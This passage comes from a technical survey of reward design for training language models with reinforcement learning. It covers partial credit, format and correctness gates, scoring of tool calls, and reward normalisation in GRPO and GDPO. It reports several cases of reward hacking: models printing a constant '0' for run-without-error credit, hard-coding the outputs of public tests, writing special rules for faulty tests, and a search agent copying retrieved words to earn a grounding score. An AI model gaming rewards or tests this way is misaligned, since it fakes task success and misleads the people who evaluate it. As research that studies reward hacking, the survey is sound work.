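The researchers' main result is a gain of 8.83 points on Codeforces, from 31.61% to 40.44%. About three of those points came with the binary part alone, which differs from ordinary GRPO in its discount for extra attempts and in how it scales advantages. The weighted partial credit added the other 5.8. Across the benchmarks, the average gain was 3.12 points when the model had several attempts per problem, but only 1.26 points when it had one.

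These results conflict less than they seem to with Li and colleagues' failed attempt at weighting. Li and colleagues used three fixed models to sort the tests into easy, medium and hard. VeRPO recalculates the weights from the current group, so they change as the model improves. Difficulty weights without the correction for numbers were also unreliable in VeRPO's own experiments. When combined with the binary part, they did worse than the plain pass rate on all five benchmarks.

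### Correct programs that are too slow

Many programming tests check speed as well as correctness. A program that tries every possibility may pass all the small tests and time out on the large ones. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) ordered tests by the length of their input in characters to study how this affects training.

They gave a program one sixth of the reward for passing every test with an input of up to 100 characters, two sixths for up to 1,000, and so on up to five sixths for a million. Passing every test earned the full reward. Because a program has to pass all the tests at each level, it can't earn extra credit from many similar small tests, as it could if the reward were the fraction of tests passed.

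Training a 32-billion-parameter model this way gave a smoother reward signal but no better final solve rate than a binary reward. A continuous version did slightly worse. It based the reward on the length of the shortest input on which the program failed, and would give 0.5 to a program that first failed at 10,000 characters.

The researchers explain the result by breaking the graded reward into six binary ones, each with its own size limit. A program that succeeds up to 10,000 characters meets three of the six limits, so it earns 3/6. They had also trained separate models on these binary rewards. On hard problems, looser limits led to more programs that ran out of time or memory and stricter limits led to more wrong answers, but the solve rate barely changed. The graded reward, which averages the six, produced a model that fell along the same trade-off between these failures. The researchers'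 mathematical argument for this covers only a simplified training method, and they offer it as intuition.

Two of their examples show that credit for slow programs can help on some problems and hurt on others. In one problem, horizontal bars fall through a grid until something blocks them. The model trained only on the smallest tests solved it in all five attempts. In the attempt that the researchers show in full, it gave up on a clever method and simulated the fall step by step. The model trained on all the tests failed every time, and in its example attempt it kept adjusting a faster method that was wrong. The other problem, about large palindromes, needs an efficient method. The model trained on the smallest tests ran out of time in all five attempts, while the model trained on all the tests found a fast solution once.

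Zheng and colleagues suspect that finer scores don't help because they contain no information about why a program failed. So they showed the model its failed program with a summary of the test results and asked for a new solution. This raised pass@1 on LiveCodeBench to 62.6%, compared with 61.2% for a model that got the same number of extra attempts without this information. The gains were smaller and less consistent in other settings.

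### Credit for merely running

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tried an even simpler form of partial credit when they trained Qwen3-4B to write programs in Lua. A program earned 1 if it passed all the tests and 0.2 if it ran without an error but produced the wrong output. During training, the model's reward from running without errors rose faster than its reward from correct answers, and the model often announced a "draft" answer and wrote a program that only printed a fixed string such as "0".

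Two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6% of new problems from the same source as the training data, compared with 24.8% for the model trained on the binary reward. On LiveCodeBench problems they scored 18.6% and 20.2%, compared with 23.0%. The LiveCodeBench comparison is less convincing, because two other runs with the binary reward scored only 19.9% and 21.6%.

It is easy to work out when the fixed string pays. It earns 0.2 every time. Suppose a real attempt succeeds with probability p and crashes with probability c, and otherwise runs but gives the wrong output. Its expected reward is

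p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c)

A real attempt earns more on average than the 0.2 for printing "0" only if the model's chance of success is more than a quarter of its chance of crashing. A model that crashes on 40% of its attempts and succeeds on 5% would average 0.16, so it would earn more by printing "0". If it learned to crash on only 10% of attempts and still succeeded on 5%, it would average 0.22.

This may explain why a similar reward caused no obvious trouble in the Arctic text-to-SQL work, which gave 0.1 to a query that ran but returned the wrong result. With that smaller amount, a real attempt has a higher expected reward when p is greater than c/9. A model that already gets most questions right easily meets this condition.

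Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit for passing only the *public tests*, the examples shown in the problem description. Models then learned to write the expected outputs for those examples directly into their programs. A pass rate that includes public tests has the same weakness, since a program can earn credit for each output it copies.

A developer can prevent this by calculating the pass rate on hidden tests. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) do so in *COBALT*, a method for training models to revise their programs over several turns. After each attempt, the model sees one public test that it failed, and its reward is the share of hidden tests that the new program passes. After eight rounds of revision, Qwen3-8B reached 38.5% on LiveCodeBench, up from 32.3% before training. This shows that a model can improve a lot with partial credit, but the researchers didn't train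 a matching model with a binary reward.

They also swapped the expected outputs of two public tests, making the tests incorrect, and counted how often the model changed its program to satisfy them. The original Qwen3-8B did this 229 times. A version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and then COBALT did it 855 times, and in 435 of those cases it wrote a special rule for the incorrect test.

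The hidden tests gave no direct reward for such rules. A more likely cause is that feedback during training was reliable, so following it usually led to a better program. Adding training examples with wrong feedback reduced the count from 855 to 85. There was no binary version to compare, so it is unclear whether partial credit made the problem worse.

### Why the results differ

A weak model has more to gain from partial credit than a strong one, because it gets little signal from a binary reward. In VeRPO's experiments with several attempts, 60% to 70% of groups had no variance under the binary reward, compared with less than 25% for most of the training with VeRPO. But a weak model also gains more from printing a constant, because its real attempts often fail.

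A binary reward can also work from a very low starting point. When Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained models to write Fortran and OCaml, a success rate as low as 0.09% was enough to start learning. Each training step used four problems with 32 rollouts each, so if every problem had been equally hard, about one step in nine would have included a correct program. The reward stayed at zero for several steps and then rose. Partial credit is most worth trying when a correct program would take much longer than this to appear.

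The quality of the tests determines what the model learns from partial credit. In the prime-number example, adding more primes greatly reduced the reward for the constant answer without any change to the reward formula. Weighting can correct for having many easy tests, but can't make up for a case that no test covers. Binary rewards also depend on good tests, since a wrong program that passes them all earns full credit. With a pass rate, poor tests also affect the ranking of every failed program.

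Training length explains less. Early in Li and colleagues' main run, the pass rate looked like the better reward, but the binary reward did better in Mistral's run, which lasted only 250 steps. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because the two teams used different models and amounts of data per step.

Measuring only pass@1 could hide a loss from partial credit. Suppose one model solves half of all problems every time and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem half the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but with 16 attempts the first still solves 50% and the second almost 100%. Li and colleagues found little change in pass@1 for three of their four pairs, but a drop in pass@16 for all four. One possible reason is that partial credit makes a model settle on whichever approach passes the most tests early on, and so try fewer alternatives. The VeRPO and COBALT comparisons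 use pass@1, so they would not show such a drop.

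## Gates that decide when credit is paid

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' model earned 0.2 by printing "0", and He and colleagues' video model collected its format reward by guessing at once. In both cases the model could earn an easy part of the reward without doing the hard part. A developer can make the easy part smaller, or attach a condition to it. Such a condition is a gate. In the general formula near the start, one gate covered the whole reward, but a gate can also cover a single part:

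R = u + g × v

Here the model always earns u, and it earns v only if the condition holds and g is 1. Gates differ mainly in what they check:

- A *format gate* checks the layout. The verifier doesn't grade a malformed answer at all.
- A *hierarchical gate* checks an earlier part of the answer. A later part counts only if the earlier one is right.
- A *correctness gate* checks whether the model solved the task. Secondary bonuses, such as one for brevity, count only if it did.

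Suppose a user asks about the weather in Lyon on Friday. The model can answer by calling a *tool*, a function that other software runs for it. The right call is `weather(city=Lyon, day=Friday)`, written between two tags. Another tool, `events`, takes the same arguments but lists concerts. The reward is 0.1 for the tags, 0.3 for the right tool, 0.4 for the right arguments and 0.2 for brief reasoning. The table applies one gate at a time to the same six answers. We assume that without a format gate, the verifier can find a call outside the tags.

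| Answer | Simple addition | Format gate | Hierarchical gate | Correctness gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right call, tags, brief | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right call, no tags, brief | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right call, tags, long | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong tool, right arguments, tags, brief | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Right tool, wrong arguments, tags, brief | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Wrong tool, wrong arguments, tags, brief | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

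With simple addition, asking for concerts in Lyon scores higher than asking for the weather in the wrong city. Only the hierarchical gate reverses that order. The correctness gate subtracts 0.2 from both answers because neither solves the task, so their order doesn't change. The format gate affects only the untagged answer, which drops from second place to last. A developer who wants all three effects can combine the gates.

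### Format gates and the parser's mistakes

Mistral's reward rule for *Magistral* is a format gate with a small bonus for passing it. A response scores 0 if its format is wrong, 0.1 if its format is correct, and another 0.9 if its answer is also correct. To pass the gate, a response must start with an opening reasoning tag and contain exactly one pair of these tags. A mathematics answer must also have a box in the part after the reasoning, and a programming answer must have a code block labelled with its language. The verifier then grades the last box or the first code block.

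Simply adding the same amounts would change the reward only for a right answer in the wrong format, from 0 to 0.9. SWE-RL gave a malformed patch −1, which is harsher than 0.

Errors in the parser, the code that finds and reads the answer, affect the same answers. A correct program receives no credit if its code block lacks a language label. If a model writes a rough sketch in one code block and the finished program in the next, the verifier grades the sketch.

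Parser errors do more harm when they follow a pattern. If the parser rejected a random 10% of correct answers, correct answers would still average 0.9, far above the 0.1 for wrong ones, and training would mostly work. If it always rejected one way of writing an answer, training would steer the model away from that notation. This does little harm if the model can write the answer another way, but otherwise its correct answers to that problem are always scored as wrong, however well it reasons.

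Mistral reduced this risk by choosing its problems carefully. It removed proofs and problems with several parts, which are hard to check by program, and rewrote multiple-choice questions. This and other cleaning cut the mathematics set from 699,000 problems to 501,000. Mistral then sampled 16 solutions per problem and dropped the easiest problems and those that the model never solved, which left 38,000. This filter was meant to adjust the difficulty, but it would also remove any problem whose correct answers the verifier always rejected. Mistral also dropped problems where most samples agreed on an answer that differed from the reference, because the reference was probably wrong. A parser that failed to recognise an equivalent answer would produce the same pattern.

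A format condition can also misfire through its arithmetic. ReSearch (2025), a method for training models to use a search engine, reportedly scores answers by *F1*, a measure of word overlap:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

The reward is F1 whenever F1 is above zero. If F1 is zero, a well-formatted answer gets 0.1 and a malformed one gets 0. Format therefore matters only for answers with no overlap, which is the opposite of a format gate.

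The rule can also give a lower reward to an answer that slightly overlaps the reference than to one with no overlap. If the reference has two words and the model writes 38 words that include one of them, F1 is 2/40, or 0.05. Without the correct word, the answer would have received 0.1. In a GRPO group with three well-formatted answers that have no overlap, the partly matching answer would get an advantage of −1.73 and each of the others +0.58.

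Short answers never reach the dip, because F1 falls below 0.1 only when the answer and reference together have more than 20 words for every word they share. When a long answer does, the penalty may help by discouraging rambling. The dip is still easy to remove, either by awarding the larger of F1 and 0.1 or by using a rule like Mistral's, which gives well-formatted answers 0.1 + 0.9 × F1. Under that rule, the 38-word answer would get 0.145.

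### Three ways to score a tool call

The parts of a tool call depend on each other, since the right arguments are useless if they go to the wrong tool. Researchers have scored these calls by adding up credit for each part, by requiring every part to be correct, and by giving credit for later parts only if the earlier ones are correct.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, add the parts. A correctly formatted response earns 1 point. A separate correctness score compares the model's calls with the reference calls:

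match = overlap in tool names + overlap in parameter names + number of correct values

correctness = 6 × match / (largest possible match) − 3

Each overlap is the number of names the two sides share, divided by the number of distinct names across both. Correctness runs from −3 to 3, so the total reward runs from −3 to 4. For the weather request, the largest possible match is 4, with 1 point for the tool, 1 for the parameter names and 2 for the values.

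*Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1* (Zhang, Dong et al., 2025) gives a reward of 1 if the tags are right and the call matches the reference in its tool and every argument, and 0 otherwise. The verifier parses the call as structured data, so the order of the arguments doesn't matter.

*MATCH* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses a hierarchical gate. A call scores 0.4 for the right tool, another 0.3 if it also has a full set of correct parameter names, and the last 0.3 if it has a full set of correct values as well. A call to the wrong tool scores nothing for its arguments. The reward also includes a small separate term for format, which the table leaves out.

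| Call, in the correct format | Added parts | All or nothing | Hierarchical gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `weather(Lyon, Friday)` | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| `weather(Paris, Friday)` | 2.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| `weather(Paris, Monday)` | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| `events(Lyon, Friday)` | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| `events(Paris, Monday)` | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Under the published additive formula, a request for concerts in Lyon on Friday gets the same reward as a request for Friday's weather in Paris. Liu and colleagues call this *credit leakage*. Their own rule prevents it, but gives the same reward whether one value is wrong or two.

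### Why two studies of tool calls disagree

Qian and colleagues found that finer scoring worked better. They replaced their graded score with progressively coarser versions, the last of which gave credit for correctness only if the whole set of calls matched. Overall accuracy on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a collection of tool-use tests, fell from 46.2% with the finest version to 36.7% with the coarsest for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and from 44.1% to 36.0% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. It fell only from 53.0% to 51.4% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct.

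Zhang, Dong and colleagues found the opposite with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compared their all-or-nothing rule with versions that gave partial credit to incorrect calls and with a version that didn't require the reasoning tags. The table shows accuracy on BFCL's synthetic requests and on requests from real users.

| Reward | Synthetic | Real users | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 89.25% | 80.38% | 84.82% |
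| With 0.2 for correct format | 87.83% | 79.64% | 83.74% |
| With 0.2 for format and 0.2 for the tool's name | 88.54% | 76.61% | 82.58% |
| All or nothing, reasoning tags not required | 87.63% | 76.24% | 81.94% |

They attribute the lower scores with partial credit to reward hacking, in which the model settles for correct tags and tool names, but they don't measure this directly. The largest drop came from removing the requirement for reasoning tags. So a format gate helped this model, but a bonus for passing it lowered the results by about a point. Perhaps the tags helped because they made the model reason before making the call, as they seem to have done for the model that imitated a search engine.

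The papers disagree partly because they tested different rewards. Zhang, Dong and colleagues gave partial credit only for format and tool names, so a call with four of its five arguments right scored no higher than a call with none right. They did not test a score as detailed as the additive one. The coarsest reward that Qian and colleagues tested still gave a point for format, which the best all-or-nothing rule did not.

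The models also differed in size. A model with 1.5 billion parameters gets fewer calls completely right than one with 7 billion, so an all-or-nothing reward should leave it with more zero-variance groups. Zhang, Dong and colleagues saw only limited gains when they used their rule on models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Their training set was also far larger, with tens of thousands of examples compared with 4,000, which gives a model more chances to find a problem it can sometimes solve.

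The choice of tests also matters. The overall BFCL score in *ToolRL* includes *irrelevance detection*, which tests whether the model recognises that none of its tools fits the request. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, coarse scoring cut the irrelevance detection score from 56.4% to 12.2% but lowered accuracy on synthetic calls by only 1.5 points. Most of the model's large overall loss would therefore not show up in the single-call tests that Zhang, Dong and colleagues used. This doesn't explain the Llama result, where irrelevance detection barely changed and accuracy on synthetic calls fell from 74.4% to 52.0%.

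The two studies' absolute scores are not comparable either. Untrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 66.0% on synthetic calls in one study and 86.5% in the main results of the other. This 20-point gap is larger than any effect of the reward in either study's 7-billion-parameter runs, and probably comes from differences in the prompts and in how the evaluations parse the model's calls.

### A direct comparison of gated and added credit

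Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with each of the three kinds of reward on the 4,000 examples that *ToolRL* used. In one set of runs, the model trained on all the examples. In the other, it trained on a *curriculum*, a changing selection of examples close to its current ability plus some harder ones. The table gives overall accuracy on BFCL and on API-Bank, another test of tool use.

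| Reward | API-Bank, all data | BFCL, all data | API-Bank, curriculum | BFCL, curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing | 60.47% | 53.91% | 64.82% | 57.38% |
| Added parts | 64.32% | 57.73% | 65.33% | 60.05% |
| Hierarchical gate | 66.67% | 59.62% | 72.19% | 62.87% |

Adding the parts beat the all-or-nothing reward in every column, even with the same model that had done best with an all-or-nothing reward in the earlier study. Model size therefore can't fully explain the disagreement. The smaller training set might explain it, or the all-or-nothing run may not have reproduced the original well. On API-Bank without the curriculum, that run ended below the untrained model's 62.48%.

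The gated reward did best throughout, but without the curriculum it led the additive reward by only about two points. That lead can't all be due to the gate, because the two rewards weight format differently and only the additive one gives credit for each correct value separately. A cleaner test would keep the additive formula and change only the credit for arguments sent to the wrong tool.

The gate's lead on API-Bank grew to almost seven points with the curriculum. The curriculum uses the reward to estimate how hard each example is, so a reward that overrates calls to the wrong tool could also lead it to choose the wrong examples. Liu and colleagues don't test that explanation separately. They varied the weights of the three parts, and accuracy stayed between 69.3% and 72.5%, so the result doesn't depend on the exact split of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

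Their gate has one loophole because it doesn't penalize extra calls. A model that calls both `weather` and `events` gets the same reward as one that calls only `weather`. Under the additive formula, the unneeded `events` call would halve the overlap in tool names and lower the total from 4 to 3.25.

In *Synthesize and Reward*, Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues (2026) explicitly penalized extra calls. They trained models on tasks that need several calls in a row, such as finding an account before transferring money from it. The model can make up to 50% more calls than the reference solution without penalty, because some exploration is legitimate. When they removed this allowance, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 29.0% to 22.4%.

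Their reward is mostly a sum, but some of its parts contain hierarchical gates. A step counts as complete only if the steps it depends on came earlier, and argument values count only in a call that has the right tool and parameter names. Another part has no gate and gives a bonus for choosing tools that appear in the reference. Removing this bonus lowered the multi-turn score by 6 points, whereas a similar bonus hurt the model in *Nemotron-Research-Tool-N1*.

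The difference may come from task length. In early runs, Abdelaziz and colleagues saw the model learn to write valid calls well before it reliably chose the right tools, and it completed too few steps to learn much from the other parts of the reward. A bonus for choosing the right tool gives the model something to learn from at that stage, while a model that already gets most single calls right needs it less. However, the same score changed by 6.4 points when they used a different language model to generate the training conversations, and they describe those results as within noise. By that standard, a 6-point loss is weak evidence for the bonus.

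### A search agent that behaved well and answered badly

Correctness gates deal with bonuses for good conduct, which a model may be able to earn while failing at the task. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a case from a search agent, a model with 4 billion parameters that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The initial reward was a sum:

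R = F1 + B

F1 is the word overlap between the agent's answer and the reference. B is a behaviour score that doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. It rises when the words of the answer appear in the retrieved passages, which Verma calls *grounding*, and falls for each search, for repeated searches and for malformed tool calls.

At step 500, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly on about 26.8% of held-out questions. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. Grounding was at about 88%, and the agent made roughly one search per question. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when the responses grew until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416, so the limit wasn't the underlying problem.

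Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot and to look well grounded, but one search per question suggests a simpler strategy. An agent can avoid most of the penalties and collect the grounding reward by searching once and copying words from the results, without checking whether the passage answers the question.

The new reward multiplied the behaviour score by a smooth gate:

R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × B, where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

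The gate F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for an answer with no overlap, 0.31 for an F1 of 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer. The table uses made-up behaviour scores to compare the two rules.

| Answer | F1 | B | Simple addition | Smooth gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, good behaviour | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.29 |
| Right, wasteful | 1 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| Partly right, neutral behaviour | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
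| Wrong, good behaviour | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Wrong, wasteful | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

With simple addition, a wrong answer with good behaviour scores higher than a partly right one. The gate reverses that order. It also removes the penalties on wrong answers, so the agent loses no reward by searching wastefully on a question it gets wrong. A developer who wants to discourage waste on every question could gate only the positive part of B.

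Verma prefers a smooth gate to a strict pass-or-fail one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable. That reason doesn't apply to GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. The other, better reason is that a strict gate on F1 needs a cutoff, and answers just above and below it would get quite different rewards for the same behaviour. With a smooth gate, a nearly correct answer still gets some reward for being grounded.

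Verma reports that the exploitation stopped with the gate in place. This is one author's work on one or a few graphics processors, and the accounts of it are inconsistent. One chapter says the ungated run collapsed, while the summary of experiments lists a run without the gate as surviving with worse results. The best gated agent also used a separate technique to keep the model exploring. Two evaluations of that agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, put its average accuracy at about 30.8% and 23.1%, and Verma hasn't resolved the difference. The additive run's 26.8% at step 500 lies between them. The case clearly shows how a sum can reward the wrong thing, but the gate's effect on accuracy is much less clear.

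Better evidence for correctness gates comes from Jian and colleagues' database agent and He and colleagues' video model. Both performed better when their bonuses depended on a correct final result.

### When the gate stays shut

A gate withholds credit, so it can bring back the sparse rewards that partial credit was meant to fix. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, 85% of groups of eight contain no solution. A strict correctness gate then blocks every secondary bonus in those groups, so they give the model no signal about how to behave. Verma also warns of this and suggests using supervised training, partial credit for the task itself or easier problems before adding the gate.

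A hierarchical gate leaves fewer groups without reward variance than an all-or-nothing reward does. Suppose a model picks the right tool in 30% of its calls, gets the parameter names right in half of those, and gets the values right in 40% of the calls with correct names. Only 6% of its calls are then completely correct. With groups of four, an all-or-nothing reward would leave 78% of groups with no variance. The gated reward from *MATCH* would leave 24%, nearly all of them groups in which every call went to the wrong tool. A gate therefore leaves few groups without variance if the model already passes it fairly often, but many if passing it is the hard part of the task.

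*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reverses the correctness gate, so that secondary scores count only when every rollout in a group fails. These scores come from a *process reward model*, a neural network trained to score each step of a solution. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, only the verifier's score counts, as in ordinary GRPO. If all the answers are right, neither score has any effect. This avoids sparse rewards without letting a learned model override the verifier.

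The method gives each step credit for what follows it. If a solution has S steps with scores r_1 to r_S, the value of step j is

c_j = r_j + r_(j+1) + … + r_S

Three steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 get values of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1. A step's advantage is its value minus the mean value of all steps in the group, divided by the standard deviation of those values. Every token in the step gets that advantage.

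Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics with and without the gate. They also tried a simpler method that multiplied the same judge's step scores into one reward for the whole solution. The table shows accuracy averaged over their six tests.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Verifier only (GRPO) | 24.8% |
| Multiplied step scores on every group | 10.0% |
| Multiplied step scores only when all rollouts fail | 26.7% |
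| Step-by-step advantages on every group | 21.7% |
| Step-by-step advantages only when all rollouts fail (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Both ways of using the judge did better than ordinary GRPO when the gate was in place, but worse than using no judge when it was absent. The gate mattered more than the method of turning step scores into advantages, which changed results by only about one point with the gate.

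The gain over GRPO is smaller than the advertised figure of about 20%. That figure averages the relative gains on the six tests, including a set of school competition problems on which accuracy rose from 15.1% to 27.7%. Average accuracy rose by 3 points. Dr. GRPO, which uses no judge, reached 26.6%. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain over GRPO was 1.6 points.

This gate also uses the judge's scores where they are least reliable. Agrawal and colleagues found that the scores matched correctness reasonably well on a standard mathematics test, but that the judge gave low scores to many correct solutions on harder problems, which are the ones on which every rollout fails. Before training, the smaller model earned no reward on 46% of the prompts in one mathematics collection and 83% in a harder one, so the judge's scores could guide much of the training.

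If scores run from 0 to 1, the advantage formula tends to favor early steps, because each step's value is the sum of its own score and all later ones. Suppose every solution in a group has three steps and each step scores 0.9. The values are 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9, and the advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. The update would then discourage the last step of every solution, although it received the same score as the first. Comparing each step only with steps at the same position in other solutions would avoid this, at least when the solutions have the same number of steps.

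## How reward weights turn into training updates

GRPO trains on advantages, not raw rewards, so a reward component's influence depends on how much it varies within a group compared with the other components. If a correct answer earns 0.9 and correct formatting earns 0.1, the format bonus is a tenth of the maximum reward, but it can determine the whole update for one prompt and have almost no effect on the update for another.

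### One bonus in two groups

If a model trained with *Magistral*'s reward amounts gives eight wrong answers to a problem, four of them in the right format, then four rewards are 0.1 and four are 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the well-formatted answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. A group with four right and four wrong answers, all well-formatted, also has advantages of +1 and −1. GRPO therefore pushes the model towards well-formatted wrong answers in the first group as strongly as towards right answers in the second.

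Reducing the bonus to 0.001 still gives advantages of +1 and −1, because the mean and the standard deviation shrink by the same factor. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the size of the bonus matters again. With the original bonus, the first group has advantages of +0.05 and −0.05, and the second has +0.45 and −0.45.

Now suppose one of the eight answers is right. Four rewards are 0, three are 0.1 and one is 1.0. The mean is 0.1625, the standard deviation is about 0.32, and the advantages are about −0.51, −0.20 and +2.62. GRPO now pushes down the probability of the well-formatted wrong answers, though less strongly than for the badly formatted ones.

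More generally, let b be the bonus as a fraction of the full reward, G the group size, k the number of right answers and m the number of wrong but well-formatted ones. If every right answer is well-formatted, the well-formatted wrong answers get a positive advantage when

b × (G − m) > k

With b = 0.1 and G = 8, the left side is at most 0.8, so a single right answer is enough to make the advantage of well-formatted wrong answers negative. Larger groups and larger bonuses can raise the left side enough to keep that advantage positive. In a group of 16 with one right answer and two well-formatted wrong ones, for example, the left side is 1.4, and the two wrong answers still have a positive advantage.

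A small bonus therefore reinforces wrong answers mainly in groups where no answer is correct, which can be most groups for a weak model. Once every answer in a group is well-formatted, the bonus cancels out.

The bonus can also change which groups dynamic sampling keeps. If the filter checks whether the total reward varies, a difference in format is enough to keep a group in the batch even when all its answers are wrong. A developer who doesn't want such groups to affect training can filter on correctness instead.

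### When a small term takes over

Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when rewards are only 0 or 1. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that in a group of eight containing both rewards, the standard deviation lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division changes the relative size of updates by a factor of at most 1.51. Fractional rewards have no such limit. The study trained models to recommend lists of items and scored each item by the share of respondents who had named it. If one list in a group contains an item that 1 of 40 respondents named, and the other lists score nothing, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had named the item. One training run with this reward diverged. Another, on a different model and with a control on length, trained normally, so the 40-fold amplification is a worst case.

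Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested whether a smaller coefficient makes an extra reward safer. Agents carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and earned 10 points for success. At each step they also predicted features of what they would see next, and earned the change in their prediction score since the previous step, multiplied by a coefficient. Over an episode, these extra rewards add up to at most the coefficient, so a coefficient of 0.1 limited them to a hundredth of the reward for success.

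Wang tried coefficients of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01. All three runs collapsed, with final success rates of 1% or less. In the collapsed ALFWorld runs, the agents ended up predicting almost perfectly but completing almost no tasks. The largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in all three runs, with no trend across the tenfold range of coefficients. They can exceed the values in the eight-answer example because the software normalised up to 200 steps together. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to that of an agent trained without the prediction reward. Discarding the all-fail groups helped only partly.

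Amplification alone didn't cause the collapse. The comparison runs included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which went through the same division, and none of them collapsed. Wang argues that an extra reward is dangerous when it keeps varying within groups, dominates the advantage, and can be earned without doing the task. A format bonus usually stops varying once the model has learned the format, so by this criterion it is less dangerous than partial credit that a model can keep collecting in new ways.

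Dropping the division doesn't always help either. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping it improved results when the reward was a noisy score from a learned model, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and reliable. Without the division, a small reward component may also be too weak for the model to learn from, as happened in one of the experiments below.

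### Normalising each component separately

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a study from NVIDIA, object instead that adding rewards before normalising them loses information. Suppose a group has two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (using the standard deviation that divides by G − 1). If the totals are 0 and 2, it gives the same advantages, although the better rollout has now met both goals instead of one.

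Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), changes the order of the steps:

1. For each component, subtract its mean in the group and divide by its standard deviation in the group.
2. Multiply each result by the component's weight and add them up.
3. Normalise the sums across the whole batch, so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger.

Before the third step, totals of 0 and 1 still give −0.71 and +0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and +1.41.

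GDPO can still lose the training signal when two rewards conflict. The GDPO paper also describes three rollouts in which the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO gives each rollout an advantage of zero, while the paper says GDPO would give non-zero advantages. That is true for each reward separately, but the two sets of advantages are exact opposites, so their sum is zero unless the rewards have different weights.

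A weight's effect depends heavily on where it is applied in the calculation. The table applies several methods to the two groups of eight from the start of this section. The GDPO figures are calculated before the batch step, which rescales all groups together.

| Answer | GRPO | No division | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO, weights 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *No right answers* | | | | |
| Wrong, good format | +1.00 | +0.05 | +1.00 | +0.10 |
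| Wrong, bad format | −1.00 | −0.05 | −1.00 | −0.10 |
| *One right answer* | | | | |
| Right, good format | +2.62 | +0.84 | +3.65 | +2.48 |
| Wrong, good format | −0.20 | −0.06 | +0.62 | −0.24 |
| Wrong, bad format | −0.51 | −0.16 | −1.38 | −0.44 |

If a developer switches to GDPO but leaves the 0.1 inside the format reward, the first step erases the 0.1 and the results are those in the equal-weights column. GDPO then reinforces well-formatted wrong answers even in a group that contains a right one, which GRPO did not do. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9 applied in the second step, the bonus has a modest effect in both groups.

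*Multi-GRPO* (2025) trained an image generator on three rewards and found that changing the weights in a weighted sum can't reproduce the effect of normalising each reward separately. Raising one reward's weight from 1 to 4, 7 and then 10 improved that reward at the expense of the other two, while separate normalisation gave a better balance.

### Results with GDPO

For tool use, Liu, Dong and colleagues used the training examples and the additive reward from *ToolRL*. The figures for the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard are averages over five training runs.

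| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Same, GRPO without division | 29.3% | 0% |
| Same, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| Same, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO improves accuracy by two to three points. In the second row, without the division, the model's correctness reward rose about as much as with GDPO, but the model never learned the format.

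In the mathematics experiments, a correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned another 1. The next table shows results on the 2024 AIME, and "too long" means over 4,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy: untrained / GRPO / GDPO | Too long: untrained / GRPO / GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% / 23.1% / 29.4% | 91.5% / 10.8% / 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% / 50.2% / 53.1% | 85.6% / 2.1% / 0.2% |
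| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% / 54.6% / 56.9% | 71.3% / 2.5% / 0.1% |

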